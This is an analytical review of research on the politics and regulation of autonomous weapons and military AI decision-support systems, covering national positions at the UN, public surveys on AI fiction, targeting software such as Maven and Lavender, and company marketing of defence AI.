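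They found what they call "machine guardians" in the American papers. The papers presented autonomous weapons as machines that, like the protector in the second film, protect people from physical harm, carry out the commands of human decision-makers and use force with superhuman accuracy. A 2018 paper, for example, explained how to ensure that weapons "effectuate the intentions" of the people who design and operate them.

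Watts and Bode used an interpretive method to identify a resemblance, which does not show that American officials had the film in mind. Arms makers and military lawyers have their own reasons to promise accuracy and obedience, and they could have made the same case if no films about cyborgs existed. The article does establish that popular images of intelligent machines do not always support regulation, since a government can also use a familiar story in which the machine is on people's side to reassure them.

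### How much does military interest explain?

The simplest explanation for all three positions is that each government wants these weapons and does not want anyone to limit them. Plenty of evidence supports this view for Russia. Defense AI Observatory's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* reports that Russian leaders are pursuing military AI with growing urgency and have traditionally seen advanced technology as a foundation of military effectiveness. Nadibaidze's own list of practical motives, which includes border patrols and budgets, also supports it.

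Russia, China and the United States have very different political systems and ideas about their place in the world, yet none has supported rules that would seriously restrict its own programmes. India and Israel also resisted new rules. Unlike a Russian wish for status, an interest in the weapons can account for the positions of all five states.

Identity explains the form of Russia's resistance better than military interest does. Military interest gives Russia a reason to oppose rules, but it does not explain why Russian diplomats so often object to unequal treatment or value consensus for its own sake. At the first expert meeting of 2022, the Russian delegation complained that European Union restrictions had put it in a "discriminatory position", opposed holding most of the session formally and blocked discussion of substance. The complaint about discrimination is what one would expect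 from Nadibaidze's theory, but the delay also served Russia's interest in avoiding rules, so the episode does not prove that status was the real motive.

Beliefs about status may have larger effects outside the CCW. Solovyeva and Yablokov argue that the Kremlin's anti-Western policy of the 2010s, which peaked with the war in Ukraine, was partly based on its faith in Russian technology. If they are right, Russian leaders believed and acted on their own claims about that technology, and a purely strategic account would not explain why they overestimated their strength.

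Because Russia distrusts humanitarian arguments, Nadibaidze suggested that supporters of regulation put more weight on global stability, including the dangers of malfunction, hacking and nuclear escalation. This would appeal to Russia's view of itself as a guarantor of world security. It would also partly test the theory. If Russia rejected limits that its diplomats could present as an agreement among equals, military interest would look like the better explanation. Nadibaidze thought Russia was unlikely to change its position.

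Narrative explains less about the positions of China and the United States. China's five conditions make sense as a way to keep its options open, whatever its leaders believe about China's role in the world. American stories about guardians help make a policy attractive, but the United States would probably have adopted it without them, given its strategy of technological superiority.

### Could other states make the rules?

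Bode and colleagues conclude that the world needs new legal rules, because otherwise the practices of armed forces will continue to determine how much human control is normal. They did not expect the expert group to produce such rules, because Russia and the United States could use consensus as a veto and China's definition set a very high threshold for agreement. The group's only concrete result up to then was a list of 11 non-binding guiding principles from 2019.

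They proposed two ways around the problem. The UN General Assembly, which can decide by a two-thirds majority, could vote to start negotiations, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Or a group of states could negotiate outside the United Nations, as Canada and others did over landmines, and Norway and others did over cluster munitions. States from the Global South could lead this time. Support for rules was already broad. In October 2022, 70 states told the General Assembly that they favoured a mix of bans and regulations. This followed the approach of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to limit the rest.

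In late 2023, after the article appeared, the CCW's members asked the expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for their 2026 review conference. They did not decide whether the agreement would be binding. They kept the consensus rule, so any of the three states could still block a result.

In December 2023 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia against, China abstaining and the United States in favour. In November 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against another resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. These votes support the article's claim that most states would back some action outside the CCW. They also suggest that opposition has hardened among the main developers, or at least in the United States. But the resolutions did not open negotiations on a treaty, and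 a state that votes for more discussion may not accept binding limits.

According to the team's own theory, the states with the most weapons have the most influence over norms, whether or not they sign anything. This would be a problem for a treaty without the main developers. Bode and colleagues answer that a treaty can gradually make a weapon less legitimate even among states that stay outside it, and they cite the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The nuclear example is weak so far, because no state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty. Bode and colleagues also acknowledge that new principles would leave room for interpretation, and that the principles' success would depend on how well they dealt with the norms that practice had already set.

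## How do publics, companies and armed forces picture AI in war?

Watts and Bode found hopeful stories from the *Terminator* films in American diplomatic papers, but such papers provide little evidence of what ordinary people take from fiction. The team asked the public directly in a survey that the polling company YouGov ran in France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) reported on the survey in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*.

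The team meant to survey the four countries in Bode's plan, but YouGov did not get legal approval from the Chinese and Russian authorities, so France and India replaced China and Russia.

### Four publics

The questionnaire had ten questions, half of them open-ended, and took three or four minutes. The article covers the five questions about fiction and regulation. The researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal had earlier identified eight common stories about AI in 300 mostly English-language works, and the team adapted four of them to war:

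- **Dominance:** AI produces smarter weapons, which can attack but can also protect the people who made them.
- **Uprising:** A hostile superintelligence becomes more powerful than people and overthrows them.
- **Alienation:** Intelligent machines raise doubts about what it means to be human, and whether a machine could learn it.
- **Gratification:** Machines give people companionship as friends, guardians or servants.

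Cave and Dihal class dominance and gratification as hopes and the other two as fears. Dominance was the best-known story in all four countries, and gratification the least known. People also said that dominance had influenced their thinking the most, with uprising second everywhere except Japan. In Japan, 34 per cent said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9 per cent in India.

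The team then asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons in real life, and in what way.

| | France | India | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 508 | 510 | 508 | 511 |
| Most notable answer on whether fiction had influenced their views on regulation | 39% yes | 57% yes | 51% unsure | 51% yes |
| Answered "I don't know" when asked to explain | 58% | 50% | 76% | 42% |

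Bode and colleagues write in their conclusion that most French respondents reported an influence, but only 39 per cent did. The team drew no firm conclusion about whether fiction changes views on regulation, because too many people in all four countries could not explain their answer. Most of those who did explain wanted regulation, usually without mentioning a film or book.

The open answers about the dominance story also showed that few people welcomed the prospect of military superiority. Many feared that the wrong people would use AI for bad purposes, or that it would malfunction. The team concluded that the *Terminator* image might matter less than many people assume, though the uprising story still came second in three of the four countries.

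Some answers were specific to one country. More than a quarter of Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly Indian films such as *Robot* and *2.0*. Some Japanese respondents objected to war itself. Nobody in France named a French story about weaponised AI, but a few quoted a warning attributed to Rabelais that science without conscience ruins the soul.

The team interpreted the answers without statistical analysis, so differences between countries need to be read with care. In a random sample of about 500 people, chance can shift a percentage by around four points. The gap between Japan's 34 per cent and India's 9 per cent is much too large to be due to chance, but the gap between India and the United States on regulation might be.

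Other features of the survey could have affected the results. Earlier research suggests that East Asian respondents avoid extreme answers, which may explain some of the uncertainty in Japan. Indian respondents answered in English, which may have favoured people who know English-language films. Several questions required people to judge what had influenced their thinking, which is hard. In India, 15 per cent of the answers to the last question were invalid, and some of these appeared AI-generated. The survey is about four years old, and many more people have used AI since.

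The uncertainty matters for a legal argument against autonomous weapons. The Martens Clause, a provision of the law of armed conflict, protects people in cases that no treaty covers by appealing to "the dictates of public conscience". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch have used polls by the company Ipsos to argue that the public conscience rejects these weapons. Bode and colleagues doubt that such polls are strong enough evidence for this claim when people know so little about the subject. The polls also found majority support in India, where 56 per cent supported autonomous weapons in 2020. Still, people can object to machines killing without human approval even if they do not know how the weapons work, so the survey weakens the argument but does not refute it.

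### Software that suggests targets

Since 2024 much of the team's work has moved from weapons to decision-support systems, which need not be connected to a weapon. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed what academics, journalists, governments and companies had published about these systems. Some organise data that armed forces have already collected, some predict what an enemy will do, and some recommend a course of action. In targeting, a system might combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted communications, mark possible targets on a map, estimate the harm to civilians and suggest a weapon. Officially, a person then decides whether to strike.

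The American military started Project Maven in 2017 to search its drone video, which amounted to more than 4 million hours by 2019. Maven's screen now marks potential targets with yellow boxes and outlines no-strike zones in blue. An American official said the military had relied on Maven in more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A targeting expert told Bloomberg he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

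Maven was less accurate than people at identifying tanks. Analysts at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven could do so 60 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent on a cloudy or snowy day. These figures date from early 2024, and newer software may well be more accurate.

Israel's use of such systems in Gaza has drawn the most attention. Most of the public evidence comes from *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, whose journalists interviewed Israeli military insiders. According to their reports, Israel used three systems together:

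- Gospel suggests buildings to attack.
- Lavender scores each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
- Where's Daddy tracks whether people on the target list have entered their homes.

The journalists' sources said that intelligence staff checked samples of Lavender's list for the first two weeks of the war and stopped when it appeared to be 90 per cent accurate, which would mean that one in ten people on it was there by mistake. Staff reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, making sure that it was a man. The Israeli military disputes this, saying that the systems only help analysts to cross-reference intelligence and that human analysts always identify the targets.

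Nadibaidze and colleagues could not verify these accounts, and they do not blame the software alone for the destruction in Gaza. Israel had reportedly widened its human targets from senior commanders to all suspected Hamas operatives and accepted more civilian deaths in each attack. Software that produces targets quickly does far more damage under such rules than under strict ones.

The review also describes possible benefits. Software can sort material that would take analysts weeks or months, and it could help commanders warn civilians or predict damage to a power plant. Ukraine uses Palantir's software to plan mine clearance as well as to find Russian forces. As with air defence systems, the main danger is that people may approve suggestions without checking them. One study of Ukraine's experience found that operators had only two to five seconds between identifying a target and engaging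 it.

Specialists disagree about whether software should nominate targets. Some think this is unsafe, but accept software that identifies targets for people to check. Others see no problem with it, since commanders must vet every target anyway. The second view holds only if commanders really do vet the targets, and the reports about Maven and Lavender give reasons to doubt that they always do. The term "decision support" also implies that the software helps people to decide, which Nadibaidze (2024) questioned in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*.

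The review recommends practical guidelines, training on the weaknesses of both people and machines, and limits on the pace of targeting in populated areas. In April 2025 Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze, Qiao-Franco and Zhang took the subject to the UN Secretary-General, who had invited views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. In AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, they objected that UN debates concentrated on weapons, the last stage of targeting, and made three recommendations:

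1. States, companies and researchers should recognise that the way they design and use these systems influences what others will consider acceptable. The General Assembly's First Committee should make decision-support systems central to its debate on military AI.
2. They should record problematic practices as well as good ones, from development through to reviews after use.
3. States should work out guidance and regulation together with academics, civil society and international organisations, and develop operational standards at the same time.

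The Secretary-General's report on the consultation, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), includes the submission.

The second recommendation is the most distinctive, because governments prefer to talk about their good practices. It also depends on armed forces disclosing their bad ones. Nadibaidze told the Canadian group Project Ploughshares (Marijan, in *Q&A*) that the software's exact role is also hard to trace, because it can influence a decision indirectly. She thought that a new binding agreement was unlikely unless a limited group of states adopted one, and that standards and political declarations were more realistic in the short term.

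### How companies present the software

Technology companies build much of this software. Google did not renew its Maven contract after its employees' protest in 2018. Huelss returned to the company in February 2025 with a commentary on big technology firms, military AI and "the Trump effect", *Google's Brave New World?*

Palantir and Anduril openly present themselves as defence companies. Nadibaidze told Marijan that the companies also promote political narratives, which she thinks researchers should examine critically. Her article *Startups Envisioning Algorithmic Warfare* (2025) covers what American technology companies say about defence AI and the kind of war they foresee.

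Vanderborght and Nadibaidze (2026), in *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles*, studied the images in "virtual military demonstrations", in which Palantir and Anduril show their decision-support software online. They argue that the companies use these demonstrations to claim "epistemic authority", or acceptance as experts on what future war will be like. A company with this authority can help define the military problem that its own product is supposed to solve. The demonstrations make algorithmic warfare look clean and controllable, and present it as a strategic and moral necessity for Western democracies.

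The style has spread beyond the two firms. *Demonstrating the Future of War* (2025), an Opinio Juris blog post about the research, describes similar material from Shield AI and Saronic in the United States and from Helsing and Quantum Systems in Europe. This material typically combines glossy images and electronic music with technical or military experts explaining the product.

Promotional material is good evidence of what a company wants buyers to believe, but not of how well the software works, because the company chooses the scenario and can leave out the failures. Viewers cannot learn from a polished video that a system's accuracy halves in snow, as Maven's did. Nor can they learn how long a real officer looks at a suggested target, or whether that officer would dare to reject it. Slick advertising does not mean the product is bad, either. Finding out whether the demonstrations persuade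 anyone would require research on their viewers.

### Who sees the battlefield?

Armed forces picture AI as a way to see everything on the battlefield. Huelss (2024) argues in *Transcending the fog of war?* that AI may leave soldiers seeing less. The article came out online in 2024 and in a journal issue in May 2025.

Scholars of drone warfare use the term "scopic regime" for an established way of seeing and the claims to truth that people base on it. A drone operator, for example, watches video of a place thousands of kilometres away and treats it as knowledge of what is happening there. Huelss thinks a "post-scopic" regime is emerging, in which human sight is no longer the main basis for knowing, deciding and acting. Sensors and algorithms do more of the perceiving, and people receive a filtered result.

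Huelss's main example is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to connect sensors and forces across the military, which was made public in 2022. American officers have long described decisions as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The plan compresses these into "sense, make sense, and act", and assigns much of the first two stages to AI. Huelss also discusses Maven and Palantir's and Anduril's command software. In a Palantir demonstration from 2023, an operator types questions to a language model, which replies with recommended actions.

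Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that shares its name with the villain of the *Terminator* films, searched Pakistani mobile phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Leaked files listed Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan had interviewed the group's leaders, including Osama bin Laden, so his travel and contacts as a journalist matched those of a courier. The software turned invisible phone signals into a tidy map of his movements, but the map did not show analysts the innocent explanation for them.

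An enemy could also deceive such software. In one experiment, researchers placed a specially designed patch next to a banana, and an image classifier labelled the scene a toaster with high confidence. A person would not make that mistake, but an operator who sees only the classifier's output might not notice it. Huelss calls the result an "algorithmic fog of war", in which operators have more data than before but are effectively blind.

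Huelss's argument is more convincing as a warning than as an account of current practice. He relies largely on strategy papers, statements by officials and companies, and laboratory experiments, and he acknowledges that little about the Pentagon's plan is public. These sources show what the military hopes to build, but not how operators behave when they use it. The break with the past may also be less sharp than "post-scopic" suggests, since the Patriot crews of 2003 already judged aircraft by symbols on a screen. Although Huelss says that official discussion almost entirely ignores the weaknesses of machine vision, he notes that in 2019 the Pentagon invited proposals for a four-year programme to protect AI against deception.
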